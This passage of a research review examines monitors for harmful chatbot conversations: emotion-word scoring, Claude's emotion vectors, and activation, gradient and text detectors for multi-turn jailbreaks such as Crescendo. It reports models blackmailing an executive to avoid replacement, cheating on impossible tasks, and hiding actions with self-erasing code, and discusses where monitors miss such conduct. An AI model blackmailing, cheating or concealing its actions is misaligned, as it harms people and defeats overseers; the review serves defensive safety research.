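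The improvement from the added posts is less certain than it appears in the table. The test posts about risk factors were synthetic, while the unrelated posts came from real Reddit users. The second classifier had seen many synthetic posts in training, so it may have partly learned to recognise ChatGPT's style. Both classifiers also read each post in isolation, and Ghanadian and colleagues leave how risk builds over time to future work.

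### GAUGE: emotion from word probabilities

Park and colleagues designed GAUGE to estimate whether a chatbot's reply is pushing a conversation's emotional state in a harmful direction. It uses the probabilities that the model computes for possible next tokens, including those for words that never appear in the reply, and doesn't read hidden activations.

At every token of a reply, GAUGE records the log-probability the model gives to each word in a list of emotion words. For example, after "I understand why you feel", the model might give "hopeless" a probability of 2% and "proud" a probability of 0.01%, which have natural logarithms of about −4 and −9. If the model's vocabulary splits a word into pieces, GAUGE adds the pieces' log-probabilities. It then averages each word's values over the reply to get a list z, with one number per emotion word.

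GAUGE learns which words go with harm from dialogues labeled harmful or safe. It starts with a weight of zero for every word, then adds a scaled copy of z for each harmful dialogue and subtracts a scaled copy for each safe one. The resulting list of weights is λ. GAUGE scores a new reply by the cosine similarity between λ and z. In the formulas below, ẑ is z scaled to length 1, and α and β control how quickly the weights change. The numbers are invented.

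```
calibration:   λ ← (1 − β) λ + α S ẑ      S = +1 if harmful, −1 if safe
score:         NRS = cos(λ, z)

λ = (0.8, −0.6)      weights for "hopeless" and "proud"

z = (−4, −9)         NRS =  2.2 / 9.85 =  0.22
z = (−9, −4)         NRS = −4.8 / 9.85 = −0.49
```

The reply in which "hopeless" was the more likely word gets the higher score. Although NRS stands for Negative Risk Shift, it measures a level, because the formula compares each reply with a fixed profile rather than with the previous reply. To see whether a reply pushed the conversation's emotional state up or down, a monitor would have to subtract the previous turn's score.

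A second score, Absolute Risk Potential, is meant to detect a conversation that stays in a high-risk state. It converts each number in z to standard deviations from its usual value, written Z(zᵢ), and takes a weighted average:

```
ARP = Σ λᵢ Z(zᵢ) / Σ λᵢ
```

The denominator, which is the sum of the weights, can flip the sign of the score when some weights are negative. Suppose "hopeless" is one standard deviation more likely than usual and "proud" is one standard deviation less likely. With weights of 0.8 and −0.6, the score is 1.4/0.2, or 7. With weights of 0.6 and −0.8, the same reply scores −7, even though "hopeless" still counts towards harm and "proud" against it.

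Park and colleagues tested GAUGE with Llama 3.1 8B on the emotional and mental-health risk parts of DiaSafety, a collection of labelled dialogues. They compared it with three safety classifiers and with safety instructions in the model's prompt. F1 is a score from 0 to 1 that drops when a detector misses cases or raises false alarms.

| Method | AUROC | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| GAUGE, averaged over tokens | 0.670 | 0.642 |
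| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.588 | 0.363 |
| HateBERT | 0.508 | 0.628 |
| Safety instructions | 0.504 | 0.206 |
| ToxicBERT | 0.337 | 0.261 |

GAUGE did best, but its AUROC of 0.670 means it ranked a harmless dialogue above a harmful one about a third of the time. Its F1 is hardly better than HateBERT's, whose AUROC was close to chance. If about 45% of the dialogues are harmful, a detector can reach an F1 of 0.62 by flagging every dialogue.

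The comparison also favours GAUGE, because it learned its weights from DiaSafety's training dialogues, while HateBERT and ToxicBERT were built for abusive language. A text classifier trained on the same dialogues would be a fairer comparison. The labels may also not match the replies being scored, because Park and colleagues describe scoring replies that Llama generated, while DiaSafety's labels judge the replies in the original dialogues. Each dialogue gets a single score, so the test can't show whether GAUGE gives any warning before a harmful reply.

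On MinorBench, a set of 299 prompts unsuitable for children, GAUGE missed 6% and Llama Guard missed 97%. Park and colleagues give no false-alarm rate for this test, and a detector that flagged every prompt would miss none. GAUGE's clearest advantage is that it adds little computation. It reuses probabilities the model already computes, and slowed replies by only 2 to 3%.

### Emotion readings inside Claude

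Sofroniew and colleagues read activations directly, using emotion vectors they built from Claude's short stories. Similar emotions have similar vectors, and *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) points out that the main differences between the vectors roughly correspond to how pleasant and how intense the emotions are. On a large collection of documents, each vector was most active on passages clearly linked to its emotion.

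Vocabulary may explain part of this. When *World Properties without World Models* repeated the method with other stories, the resulting directions identified emotions better than word vectors for the emotion names alone, but only by 0.04 to 0.13 in AUROC. Vocabulary can't easily explain the painkiller test, where only the dose changed, or the effects of steering.

In one steering experiment, Claude plays an email assistant at a company and learns that an executive plans to replace it with another system and is having an affair. An early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 resorted to blackmail in 22% of runs across a set of such scenarios. Strengthening the "desperate" vector raised that rate, and strengthening "calm" lowered it. Steering moderately toward anger also increased blackmail, but at high strength the model told the whole company about the affair and lost its leverage. Weakening "nervous"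 increased blackmail too.

Without steering, the "desperate" reading first rose as Claude processed the executive's pleas to a colleague to keep the affair quiet. It rose again as Claude weighed its own situation and chose blackmail. A chart without the text would show two similar peaks, although the first relates to a character in an email and the second to the model.

Anthropic suggests monitoring deployed models for spikes in desperation or panic, which could trigger a closer check of the model's output. One vector might cover many kinds of misbehaviour that nobody had listed in advance. The timing of the readings would matter, though. In a programming task with an impossible time limit, the "desperate" reading rose after each failed attempt, peaked as Claude considered cheating, and fell once the cheat had passed the tests. A monitor that took readings only at the end would have recorded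 a low value just after the misbehaviour.

### Would emotion readings miss dangerous behaviour?

Anthropic used emotion vectors again in its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which reports its tests of that model. It applied them to misbehaviour and, in a welfare assessment, to questions about the model itself. Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, argues that the published results leave open what the vectors measure, and that whether emotion-based monitoring is reliable depends on what they measure.

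In tasks the model couldn't complete honestly, desperation rose until the model found a shortcut, then fell. In one of these tasks, an impossible proof, desperation rose during honest attempts, dropped when the model settled on a trivial trick, and spiked again when the model doubted the trick. "Hopeful" and "satisfied" then rose as the model presented a wrong proof.

Destructive actions, by contrast, became more common when the model was steered towards positive emotions. Steering towards negative emotions made it deliberate more and act destructively less often. In other episodes, the model covered up what it had done, once with code that erased itself and once by widening a confidence interval to look less suspicious. For these episodes, the system card reports SAE features and a tool's verbal descriptions of the activations, but no emotion readings.

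Peiris gives two explanations. The model may have internal states that work like emotions and drive its behaviour, in which case desperation pushes it towards cheating. Or the model may represent its situation, such as having few options left or hiding a violation in a monitored environment. People describe such situations in emotional language, so vectors built from emotional stories would pick up part of that representation. They would miss any part unrelated to all 171 emotions.

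Peiris thinks the situational explanation fits better, because one mechanism explains all three kinds of behaviour. Negative emotions seem to prevent destructive actions but precede cheating. A "paranoia" vector and a "perfectionist" vector both made the model more careful, although perfectionism is a personality trait. "Satisfied" rose when the model had achieved nothing.

These points are suggestive but far from decisive. Different emotions could have different effects, as they do in people, who may cheat when desperate and take risks when cheerful. Satisfaction with a wrong proof is unsurprising if the model represents the proof as finished. Peiris objects that an emotional account this flexible would be hard to disprove, but almost any change in readings can also be redescribed as a change of situation. Peiris also writes that steering with desperation changed the model's tone but not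 its behaviour. Sofroniew and colleagues reported that cheating increased, in some cases with no visible emotion in the text, which is nearly the opposite result.

The proposed test is still worth running. Anthropic could apply the emotion vectors to the cover-up episodes. If the readings stayed flat while the SAE features for concealment were strongly active, an emotion monitor would miss this kind of behaviour. Anthropic could also check whether features for cheating become active before desperation rises. That order would suggest that desperation accompanies the decision to cheat without causing it. One small clue is that an SAE feature for unsafe code had a cosine similarity of only about 0.13 to even its closest emotion vectors, which were negative and intense.

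None of these episodes involved a distressed user. The man's locksmith question was also calm, so a monitor for chatbot conversations would need other readings in addition to these vectors, whatever they turn out to measure.

### Frustration that builds over repeated rejections

Something that resembles distress builds up visibly in the replies of Gemma models. In *Gemma Needs Help*, Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) tested models from seven families on problems that included impossible number puzzles, and rejected each answer with messages such as "No, that's not right. Try again." Claude Sonnet 4 scored every reply for frustration from 0 to 10. A second judge, GPT-5-mini, scored a sample of the replies and came within one point of Claude's score on 78% of them.

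Gemma 3 27B's average score rose from 1.5 on the first turn to 5.5 on the eighth. More than 70% of its eight-turn conversations reached a score of 5 or higher, the range in which it called itself horrible or said it was giving up. Some replies deteriorated into capital letters and rows of sad faces. Gemini models were also prone to this, but they stayed coherent. In every other family, fewer than 1% of conversations reached 5. *Failing to ragebait the new Gemma*, an online follow-up, found that Gemma 4's frustration still rises with each rejection, but far less.

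The users in these tests were mostly neutral, so the trend comes from the model. It also depends on how a company trains its model. Soligo and colleagues had models continue the same partly written replies before and after the training that turns them into assistants. Gemma, Qwen and OLMo expressed similar amounts of frustration before that training, but afterwards Gemma expressed more and the other two less. A distress threshold set using Qwen would therefore not suit Gemma.

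Soligo and colleagues reduced frustrated replies by using direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour one reply over another. Training on 280 pairs, each with a calm reply and a frustrated one, cut the share of highly frustrated replies from 35% to 0.3%. Readings from inside the model indicated that the training had reduced negative emotion there as well as in the text.

That check matters because training could make a model sound calm without changing what caused the outbursts. Anthropic warns that models trained to suppress emotional expression might learn to mask their internal representations. *Opus 4.7 Part 3: Model Welfare*, an online commentary, raises the related worry that a company relying on emotion readings may end up optimising the readings themselves, which would make them less useful as a warning.

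### A sad reading and a good reply

Even an accurate sadness reading can mislead when a chatbot is comforting someone. Suppose a woman says, over three messages, that her father died in March, that she has found an old voicemail from him, and that she can't stop crying and has told nobody. One chatbot acknowledges the loss, then asks what he was like, and finally says this sounds unbearably lonely and asks who she could call tonight. Another tells her to look on the bright side, then suggests a photo album, and finally recommends a comedy.

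In a made-up example, the sadness readings for the first chatbot's replies might be 0.3, 0.9 and 1.5, because each reply addresses more of her grief. The second chatbot's might be 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. A monitor that flagged rising sadness would flag the first chatbot, even though it responded better than the second, which ignored her.

GAUGE has the same weakness. Park and colleagues acknowledge that "I understand why you feel hopeless" could get a high risk score because it contains words for negative feelings. AERIC, covered in a later section, makes an allowance for supportive replies.

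Monitoring warmth instead wouldn't solve the problem, because harmful replies can be warm too. Sofroniew and colleagues found that the "loving" vector became active before and during an empathetic reply to a user who said everything was terrible, but strengthening the same vector led Claude to endorse a delusion. Park and colleagues describe the case of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old who died by suicide after becoming attached to a Character.AI chatbot that played a romantic role. When he asked what would happen if he came home right away, the chatbot encouraged him affectionately, answering, "please do, my sweet king".

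Readings from the woman's own messages would at least show that her distress was rising, whichever chatbot she was talking to. They couldn't show whether the chatbot was helping, since a model can detect distress and still fail to act on it. When a user's distress rises, a monitor could check whether the next reply offers support or deepens the danger.

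## Tracking conversations that work towards a harmful request

A distress reading can miss a user who stays calm and works towards dangerous help in small steps, as the man did when he asked about locks. Most research on this pattern uses attacks in which a person or program tries over several messages to get an answer the model should refuse. Researchers have built detectors that use a model's activations, its gradients or only the text of the conversation. The detectors' scores depend heavily on which harmless conversations the researchers compare with the attacks.

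### A harmfulness direction that works better in late turns

Husieva and Alvarez used three automated attack programs, Crescendo, ActorAttack and X-Teaming, on three open-weight models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. They built a harmfulness direction from JailbreakBench, a list of 100 harmful goals, each paired with a harmless goal on the same topic. They took a difference of means within the pairs, so a topic such as chemistry would appear on both sides and largely cancel out. They made one version of the direction from goals presented as single messages and another from the last turns of whole conversations, using attacks for the harmful goals and ordinary dialogues for the harmless ones. Both versions used position A, the last token of the user's message.

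The researchers then tested the directions on conversations about 50 harmful and 50 harmless goals from another collection, WildJailbreak. AUROC was lowest in early turns and substantially higher in middle and late ones, especially for the direction made from final turns. Part of this rise may come from how that direction was made, since a direction made from final turns should work better on late messages than early ones. The harmful and harmless goals also weren't matched by topic. The harmless ones include removing rust from a bike and finding the Hollywood Walk of Fame, so a detector that only recognised alarming subjects could do well.

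At the final turn, the researchers compared the full conversation with two altered versions, one containing only the latest message and the other containing the whole conversation pasted into a single user message. AUROC generally fell in both cases.

These comparisons help test an explanation that Husieva and Alvarez themselves offer, that late messages simply state the harmful intent more openly. If that were the whole explanation, removing the earlier turns should make little difference. The drop suggests that the activation also carries useful information from those turns. But the earlier turns can be explicit too, particularly if the model's replies already contain harmful material, and a text-only monitor could also read those replies.

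The comparison covers only the final turn, so it also can't explain why AUROC rises from early to late turns. As an invented example, suppose AUROC for the full conversation rises from 0.65 to 0.90. If AUROC for the latest message alone rises from 0.60 to 0.80, more explicit messages could account for most of the rise, even though history helps at both points. If it stays at 0.60, more explicit messages couldn't account for any of the rise. Researchers would need to measure AUROC for the latest message alone at every stage to distinguish these cases.

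An experiment with an AI agent suggests that wording can explain much of a probe's signal. *A Push Down the Mountain* (2026) used 1,710 moments when an agent received a request to collude. Among requests made on the same date, a probe predicted whether the agent would comply with the request, with an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.78 for a text classifier based on word counts. Word counts are crude, so a better text-only monitor might match the probe.

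A high harmfulness reading might identify a user who is seeking dangerous help without showing whether the model will provide it. Husieva and Alvarez made a separate direction from successful and failed attacks, counting an attack as successful if a judge scored the final reply at least 0.5 out of 1 on a harmfulness rubric. This direction was only weakly aligned with the harmfulness direction and was less consistent at separating its cases. Directions also transferred unevenly between the three attack programs, and worst when X-Teaming was involved, so a monitor built on one kind of attack could miss another.

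### Adding up movements along a direction

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents*, measured how far each new piece of text moved a model's activation along a safety direction, then added up the movements. They mainly studied agents that use tools such as a web browser or a file system, so a piece of text could be a user message or a tool's output. In the formula, h₀ is the activation before the conversation starts and u is the direction:

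```
total = Σ (h_{i+1} − h_i) · u = (h_{t+1} − h_0) · u
```

The intermediate activations cancel out, so the total is simply how far the model has moved along u since the start.

Harmless text also moves the activation, which can hide an attack. Suppose each harmless piece scores −3 and a harmful instruction scores +8. After four harmless pieces the total is −12. The harmful instruction raises it only to −4, so the highest total of the run is still the −3 reached after the first harmless piece. Wang and colleagues therefore removed the average harmless movement from the direction, along with the main ways harmless movements vary. Much of what they removed reflected how far the run had progressed and whether the text came from a user or a tool.

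For each of six models, with 8 to 32 billion parameters, they used 30 harmful and 30 harmless runs to make the direction, 40 harmless runs to set the threshold, and 40 of each for testing. On ASEval, which inserts harmful instructions into otherwise harmless tool-using runs, the correction raised the share of attacks caught from 7–40% to 60–85%, with no false alarms. With only 40 harmless test runs, though, the true false-alarm rate could still be nearly 9%. On MT-AgentRisk, where every user message advances a harmful task, the monitor caught all the attacks and raised false alarms on 12% of harmless runs.

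A separate check used 600 conversational attacks and 1,680 harmless conversations, with no tools involved. The harmless conversations shared topics with the attacks, which made this a harder test than comparing bikes with bombs. Using the uncorrected direction, the monitor caught 84% of successful attacks on average, with false alarms on 11% of harmless conversations. It caught at least 92% of successful attacks for five of the models but only 14% for Qwen3 30B-A3B. Any attack whose final reply wasn't a refusal counted as successful, which is a loose standard.

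The direction may respond to something other than harm. In another test, with Qwen3 8B, the researchers placed instructions inside a tool's output. The monitor flagged all the malicious instructions, but also 98% of harmless ones in the same format. The malicious ones scored higher, so harm affected the score. But at the chosen threshold, the monitor was mostly detecting out-of-place instructions.

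### A single-prompt detector in dialogue

GradSafe, a detector designed for single prompts, calculates how a model's weights would have to change to make a reply beginning with "Sure" more likely. This list of changes is called a gradient. Harmful prompts tend to produce similar gradients, so GradSafe scores a new prompt by how similar its gradient is to the average for known harmful prompts.

Sheta, Deuja and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, applied this method to one or more consecutive user messages at a time and kept the highest score in each conversation. The attacks were from MHJ, a set of 537 multi-turn attacks written by people. With Llama 3.1 8B and three messages at a time, the method distinguished the attacks from 183 harmless conversations written by Gemini 2.5 Pro with an AUROC of 0.98. The AUROC fell to 0.76 when the comparison set was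 2,000 real chatbot conversations from WildChat, which the researchers matched to the attacks for length. A threshold that flagged 9% of the Gemini conversations flagged 91% of the WildChat ones.

The amount of history mattered too, but its effect differed between models:

| Attacks, compared with real chats | One message | Three messages | All messages joined |
|---|---|---|---|
| MHJ, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
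| Successful Crescendo attacks, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| MHJ, Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.59 |

For Llama, adding more messages made detection worse. Sheta and colleagues think harmless messages dilute the harmful message's part of the gradient. The values well below 0.5 mean the detector usually ranked successful Crescendo attacks as safer than ordinary chats. An attack counted as successful only if a judge scored a reply at least 0.9 out of 1. For Qwen, joining all the messages worked best, though every score was poor.

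This result doesn't necessarily contradict Husieva and Alvarez, who found that history helped, because the two studies gave the detector different material. Sheta and colleagues joined the user's messages into one text and left out the model's replies, where the harmful content of a Crescendo attack often appears. Husieva and Alvarez kept both sides of the conversation and the boundaries between turns, and their AUROC also fell when they combined the whole conversation into one message.

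Conversation history can help a detector even when it includes only the user's messages. Qiu and Li (2026), in *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures*, used text embeddings, which are lists of numbers from a separate model that summarise a text's meaning. On attacks that spread their instructions over several messages, their detector was more accurate with all the user's messages so far than with the latest one alone. Whether history helps therefore depends on how a detector combines the messages, and researchers need to test this for each model and method.

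### Following the conversation's path through its text

*PsychoPass* (Ozmen and Majumdar, 2026) analyzed conversations without access to the model under attack. It converted each message into a list of numbers based on its words or meaning, so that each conversation formed a path through a space of texts. It measured the shape of this path, including its length, the distance between its start and end, and when unusual jumps occurred.

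The data consisted of 7,525 Crescendo attacks on four models, and the task was to predict which would succeed. A language model judged success, with a cutoff of 0.8 out of 1. The first result was an AUROC of 0.99, but this came almost entirely from conversation length. Failed attacks always ran to the limit of eight turns, while successful ones stopped after 3.3 turns on average. A classifier could get nearly everything right by counting turns, but a monitor can't use the final length of an ongoing conversation.

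To remove this advantage, the researchers kept only the first six turns of conversations that lasted at least that long. AUROC fell to between 0.65 and 0.70, and a simple method based on word frequencies did about as well as an embedding model with 8 billion parameters. About two-thirds of the attacks that the classifiers predicted would succeed failed. The data contained no harmless conversations, so the study can't show whether this method would distinguish them from attacks.

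### How early the detectors give warning

Unlike these four studies, *SafeDream* (Yan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) measures how many turns before a chatbot's first harmful reply a monitor raises an alarm. The monitor combines activation readings from Qwen 2.5 7B over several turns. The paper counts a reply as harmful if at least two of three safety classifiers flag it. If the first harmful reply comes at turn 6 and the alarm at turn 5, the lead is one turn. An alarm with a lead of zero can still come in time, because the monitor takes its reading before the model replies.

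| Study | Harmful conversations | Comparison | How early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Husieva and Alvarez | Attacks for 50 goals | Dialogues for 50 harmless goals | Weak in early turns; no alarm time |
| Wang and colleagues, conversational check | 600 attacks | 1,680 conversations on matching topics | No alarm time |
| Sheta and colleagues | 537 human-written and 149 Crescendo attacks | 2,000 real chats | Before a reply; no alarm turn |
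| Ozmen and Majumdar | About 640 attacks that succeeded at turn 6 or later | About 2,300 failed attacks | AUROC of 0.61 after two turns |
| Yan and colleagues | Attacks from three collections | Conversations on matching topics | 1.06 to 1.20 turns before the first harmful reply |

*PsychoPass* gives the longest warning, at least four turns, but with an AUROC of 0.61 it is too weak to act on alone. Yan and colleagues' warning is shorter but much more reliable, with an AUROC of about 0.91 and false alarms on 6.6 to 8.0% of harmless conversations. The text filters they tested raised alarms after the first harmful reply on average, but those filters judged each turn separately. A text classifier that reads the whole conversation would be a fairer comparison. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (Hu, Salih and colleagues, 2026)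 describes one that reached an F1 of 0.94 on 14,038 conversations, though not the ones Yan and colleagues used.

Early warnings may be hard to get from activations. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) describes a probe for agents under pressure to leak a secret. The probe was near chance at predicting whether an agent would eventually leak the secret, and was highly accurate only at the step where the leak happened.

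### Attackers and people in distress

An attacker wants forbidden material from the start, and a judge can check whether the final reply provides it. But the man who heard a hum may have had no plan when he first wrote. One of the most harmful replies he received told him that he knew what he had heard. A judge checking for forbidden information would probably mark that reply as harmless because it contains none, and a detector trained on such labels would be unlikely to flag it.

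Some of the labels in Husieva and Alvarez's test would be wrong for a distress monitor. The goals labelled harmless include the message "Sometimes I wonder what would happen if I just vanished?" and a statement about a history of trauma. Those labelled harmful include a request for a breathing technique to escape overwhelming feelings. A detector does well on this test by giving low readings to conversations built on the first two and high readings to those built on the third, even though all three people might need support.

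Crescendo attacks also differ from real chats in their language. Sheta and colleagues suggest that successful attacks scored low partly because their wording is neutral and formal, while emotionally intense real chats may produce a stronger safety gradient. A threshold low enough to catch those attacks could therefore flag many people who are frightened or grieving.

*The Dynamics of Delusion* found that the chatbot's own replies can also feed a delusion, which a detector that reads only the user's messages would miss. Wang and colleagues found a related limit when they tested their method on Agent-SafetyBench, a set of tasks where an agent takes an unsafe action without an inserted instruction or a gradual build-up. The method reached an AUROC of only 0.65 to 0.71, even for the more capable models.

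Most attacks in these studies ended within ten turns, while the longest conversation in Moore and colleagues' chat logs had thousands of messages. Even after Wang and colleagues' correction, the average harmless piece of text in the ASEval runs moved Qwen3 8B's activation slightly in the harmful direction. If that continued for hundreds of messages, the total could cross the threshold in a harmless conversation.

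Some results from attacks may still apply to conversations that harm the user. A suicidal person who asks about methods in small steps produces a conversation much like an attack, and a harmfulness direction might detect it. Researchers could test this by setting a detector's threshold on attack data, running it unchanged on logs from people who reported harm, and comparing the alarms with those from equally long, emotional conversations that stayed harmless. Clinicians would have to label the replies, because a rubric based on forbidden information would miss replies that confirm a delusion.

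## Whether the level or the trend of a reading predicts a harmful reply

A monitor that takes a reading at every turn needs a rule for when to raise an alarm. The rule can use the latest reading alone or the trend across turns. No published study seems to have compared the two on the same conversations, although several have tested part of the comparison. Studies of persona drift and distress often present their results as curves over a conversation, which can suggest that a steady rise or fall is the warning sign without showing that it predicts harm better than the latest reading.

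### Four ways to summarise the readings

Let r_t be the reading at turn t. A monitor can calculate four simple quantities from the readings so far:

```
level         r_t
change        r_t − r_{t−1}
slope         Σ (i − ī)(r_i − r̄) / Σ (i − ī)²     over the last few turns
running sum   G_t = max(0, G_{t−1} + r_t − κ)     starting from G_0 = 0
```

The slope is the slope of the straight line that best fits the last few readings, where ī is the average turn number and r̄ is the average reading. In the running sum, κ is a baseline set slightly above the readings of ordinary conversations. The sum rises when a reading is above the baseline and falls when it is below, but it can't fall below zero, so a long run of low readings doesn't cancel out a later rise.

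Here are two invented conversations in which the sixth reply is harmful. The baseline is 0.15, and the monitor raises an alarm when the running sum reaches 0.4.

| Turn | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation A, reading | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.45 |
| Conversation A, running sum | 0 | 0 | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.44 | 0.74 |
| Conversation B, reading | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.70 |
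| Conversation B, running sum | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.55 |

The slopes over the first five turns are very different:

```
A:  (−2×0.10 − 1×0.15 + 0×0.22 + 1×0.30 + 2×0.37) / 10 = 0.069
B:  (−2×0.12 − 1×0.10 + 0×0.13 + 1×0.11 + 2×0.12) / 10 = 0.001
```

In conversation A, the running sum raises an alarm at turn 5, one turn before the harmful reply. In conversation B, the first five readings give no warning. The alarm at turn 6 can prevent the reply only if the monitor takes its reading before the model answers.

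A simple rule that flags any reading above 0.2 would have raised the alarm at turn 3 of Conversation A, so that conversation doesn't show that the trend works better than the level. The running sum is more useful when a harmless conversation contains a stray high reading. If a harmless conversation reads 0.10, 0.12, 0.38, 0.11, 0.10 and 0.12, the simple rule raises a false alarm at turn 3, while the running sum reaches only 0.23 and then declines. Comparing the two rules is therefore fair only if researchers first set both thresholds to give the same false alarm rate.

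The running sum also depends on the level of the readings, not just their trend. A conversation that stays at 0.25 from the start has a slope of zero, but its running sum gains 0.10 per turn and reaches 0.4 at turn 4. This helps with conversations that begin badly and stay bad. The slope, however, can be steep because of a single jump. Over turns 2 to 6, the slope is 0.119 for conversation B and 0.075 for conversation A, although only A rose gradually.

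The change since the last turn is the noisiest of the four. If each reading has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.05, the error in the change is about 0.07, roughly the size of A's real steps. The error in a five-turn slope is only about 0.016, less than a quarter of A's slope, but the monitor has to wait five turns to calculate it.

Statisticians have long used running sums to find the point at which a process changes. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) applies this approach to language models to detect a shift soon after it happens without too many false alarms. It suggests that a monitor may need to look for a change in how each score depends on earlier ones, because successive scores are related. A distress reading may rise only because the user has moved from discussing recipes to discussing a bereavement, so a single baseline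 for the whole conversation could be wrong.

### A sum of changes can be a level

A method can use changes between turns and still depend only on the level. *NeuroFilter* (Das and Fioretto, 2026) studied AI agents that hold private records, such as those of an insurance customer, and attackers who try to extract the records over 20-turn conversations. Das and Fioretto trained a probe on the change in the model's activation from one turn to the next, which they call "activation velocity", and then added up the probe's scores.

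Das and Fioretto interpret a steadily increasing total as a sign that an attacker is steering the model. But the intermediate activations cancel out of the total, as they did in Wang and colleagues' monitor for agents. A conversation that moved gradually therefore gets the same score as one that jumped at the last turn, if both start and end in the same place. Das and Fioretto acknowledge that the total doesn't preserve the full path.

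In their insurance test with Qwen 2.5 32B, the probe missed none of the attacks. Llama Guard 4, a safety classifier that reads text, missed 65% of them and flagged every harmless conversation. The other multi-turn baseline was a set of filters built from language models. Neither baseline is a probe on the current activation alone, so the comparison can't show whether training on changes in activations helped. The labels record whether the attacker was seeking private data, even if the agent would have kept it secret, so the test measures how well the probe detects intent rather than how well it predicts a harmful reply.

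### What one reading on the Assistant Axis predicts

Lu and colleagues tested whether a reading predicts harm in the next turn. They combined 275 role prompts with 10 unrelated questions to produce 2,750 openings, and measured where the model's first reply fell on the Assistant Axis. They then followed each opening with each of 440 harmful questions, such as how to carry out a ransomware attack. A language model, DeepSeek-V3, judged whether each second reply was harmful. Its judgements had matched a human's on 91.6% of 200 examples from a related test.

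The further the first reply was from the assistant end, the more often the second reply was harmful, with a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52. The reading therefore accounted for about 15 to 27% (the square of the correlation) of the variation between openings in the rate of harmful replies. This is useful but leaves most of the variation unexplained, partly because an angel persona and a demon persona can have the same reading, as described earlier.

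The test uses a single reading, so it can only show whether the level predicts a harmful reply, not the trend. The role prompt stays in place for the second turn, so it could cause both the low reading and the harmful reply. A text-only monitor given the instruction to play a demon might make the same prediction. In a conversation with a distressed user, there is usually no such instruction, and the model may move away from its usual character over many turns. The correlation doesn't establish how well the reading would predict harmful replies in those conversations.

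In their longer conversations, as described earlier, the user's latest message accounted for most of the variation in the next reading but only about 10% of the variation in the change since the previous one. The low figure for the change might suggest that the changes have some cause other than the messages. A short calculation shows that they need not. Suppose the latest message accounts for a share p of the variation in the reading, the rest is random, and the effects of successive messages have a correlation of ρ. The share of the variation in the change that the latest message explains is then:

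```
p(1 − ρ)² / (2p(1 − ρ) + 2(1 − p))

with p = 0.6 and ρ = 0.5:   0.15 / 1.4 = 0.11
```

We might therefore see an R² of about 0.10 for the change if each reading depended only on the latest message and some noise. A falling curve would then predict the next reading only if the user continued in the same direction, and a text-only monitor could track the same movement.

The latest message also matters for harm itself. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026) studied conversations between simulated users and Replika, a companion chatbot, and found that 65.8% of the harmful replies came after the user expressed an intention to do something risky. When Replika answered such a message by supporting or mirroring the user, the reply was harmful 71.8% of the time, compared with 13.8% after the user expressed a harmful belief. A monitor that flagged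 every stated intention to do something risky could therefore anticipate about two-thirds of the harmful replies without any history or access to activations. To show that a trend has predictive value, researchers need to show that it improves on this rule.

### The closest comparison so far

Yan and colleagues come closest to testing a trend against a level, because they tried their monitor with and without its running sum. At each user message, the monitor calculates a risk score between 0 and 1 from the model's activation at layer 19. It converts the score to log-odds and adds the result to a running sum like the one above, with the average log-odds of harmless conversations as the baseline.

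When the sum is high but below the threshold, the monitor also simulates how the conversation might continue. A small network predicts the next three internal states under messages sampled from attacks, then under messages sampled from harmless conversations, and repeats this eight times for each. If the attack messages would push the sum much higher than the harmless ones, the monitor raises an early alarm. On the largest set of attacks, removing each part had a different effect:

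| Version | Attacks caught | False alarms | Average lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full monitor | 88.7% | 7.9% | 1.11 turns |
| Without the running sum | 93.8% | 13.8% | 1.49 turns |
| Without simulated futures | 75.4% | 10.2% | 0.53 turns |

The running sum reduced false alarms, but the monitor caught fewer attacks and caught them later. This matches the invented example, where a sum raises no alarm for an isolated high reading but takes longer to flag a real rise. Raising the threshold of the version without the sum might have had a similar effect. The researchers would have to compare the two versions at the same false-alarm rate to show that the sum improves the monitor.

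The researchers also trained three kinds of network to tell attacks from harmless conversations on the same topics. A network that processed each turn separately had an AUROC of 0.517, close to guessing. A transformer that processed the whole sequence had an AUROC of 0.908, which fell to 0.633 when they shuffled the turns. They conclude that how the conversation develops is essential to detection.

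The order of the turns clearly matters to the transformer, but it may not be using a trend. A network that relied mainly on the level at the last turn would also do worse after shuffling, because a different turn would now come last. This transformer had also never seen a shuffled conversation, and networks usually do worse on inputs unlike their training data. Training a second transformer on shuffled conversations would give a clearer answer.

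The result for separate turns is also surprisingly poor, because other researchers have separated attacks from harmless conversations with a single late reading, which already carries information from earlier turns. Shuffling lowered the AUROC of the turn-by-turn network from 0.517 to 0.410, which would not have happened if the network had scored each turn and combined the scores without regard to order. The way it combined the turns may therefore have put it at a disadvantage.

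The amount of warning depends heavily on which reply counts as the first harmful one. Yan and colleagues counted a reply as harmful if at least two of three safety classifiers flagged it, which gave the average lead of 1.11 turns. When all three had to flag it, the lead rose to 1.54 turns. When one was enough, the alarm came an average of 1.53 turns after the first harmful reply. The classifiers also processed each reply without the conversation before it, so they could have failed to flag a reply like the one about locksmiths.

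### Conversations that change suddenly

A trend can't give early warning if most conversations look like B. An informal experiment with Llama 3.1 70B offers weak evidence that conversations like B could be common. It used 26 long dialogues. In 14, the model had to avoid contractions such as "don't", and in the other 12, adversarial users pushed it to break safety instructions. The model broke its instructions in 21 dialogues. In 20 of those, it followed them for several turns and then abruptly stopped, most often around turn 10.

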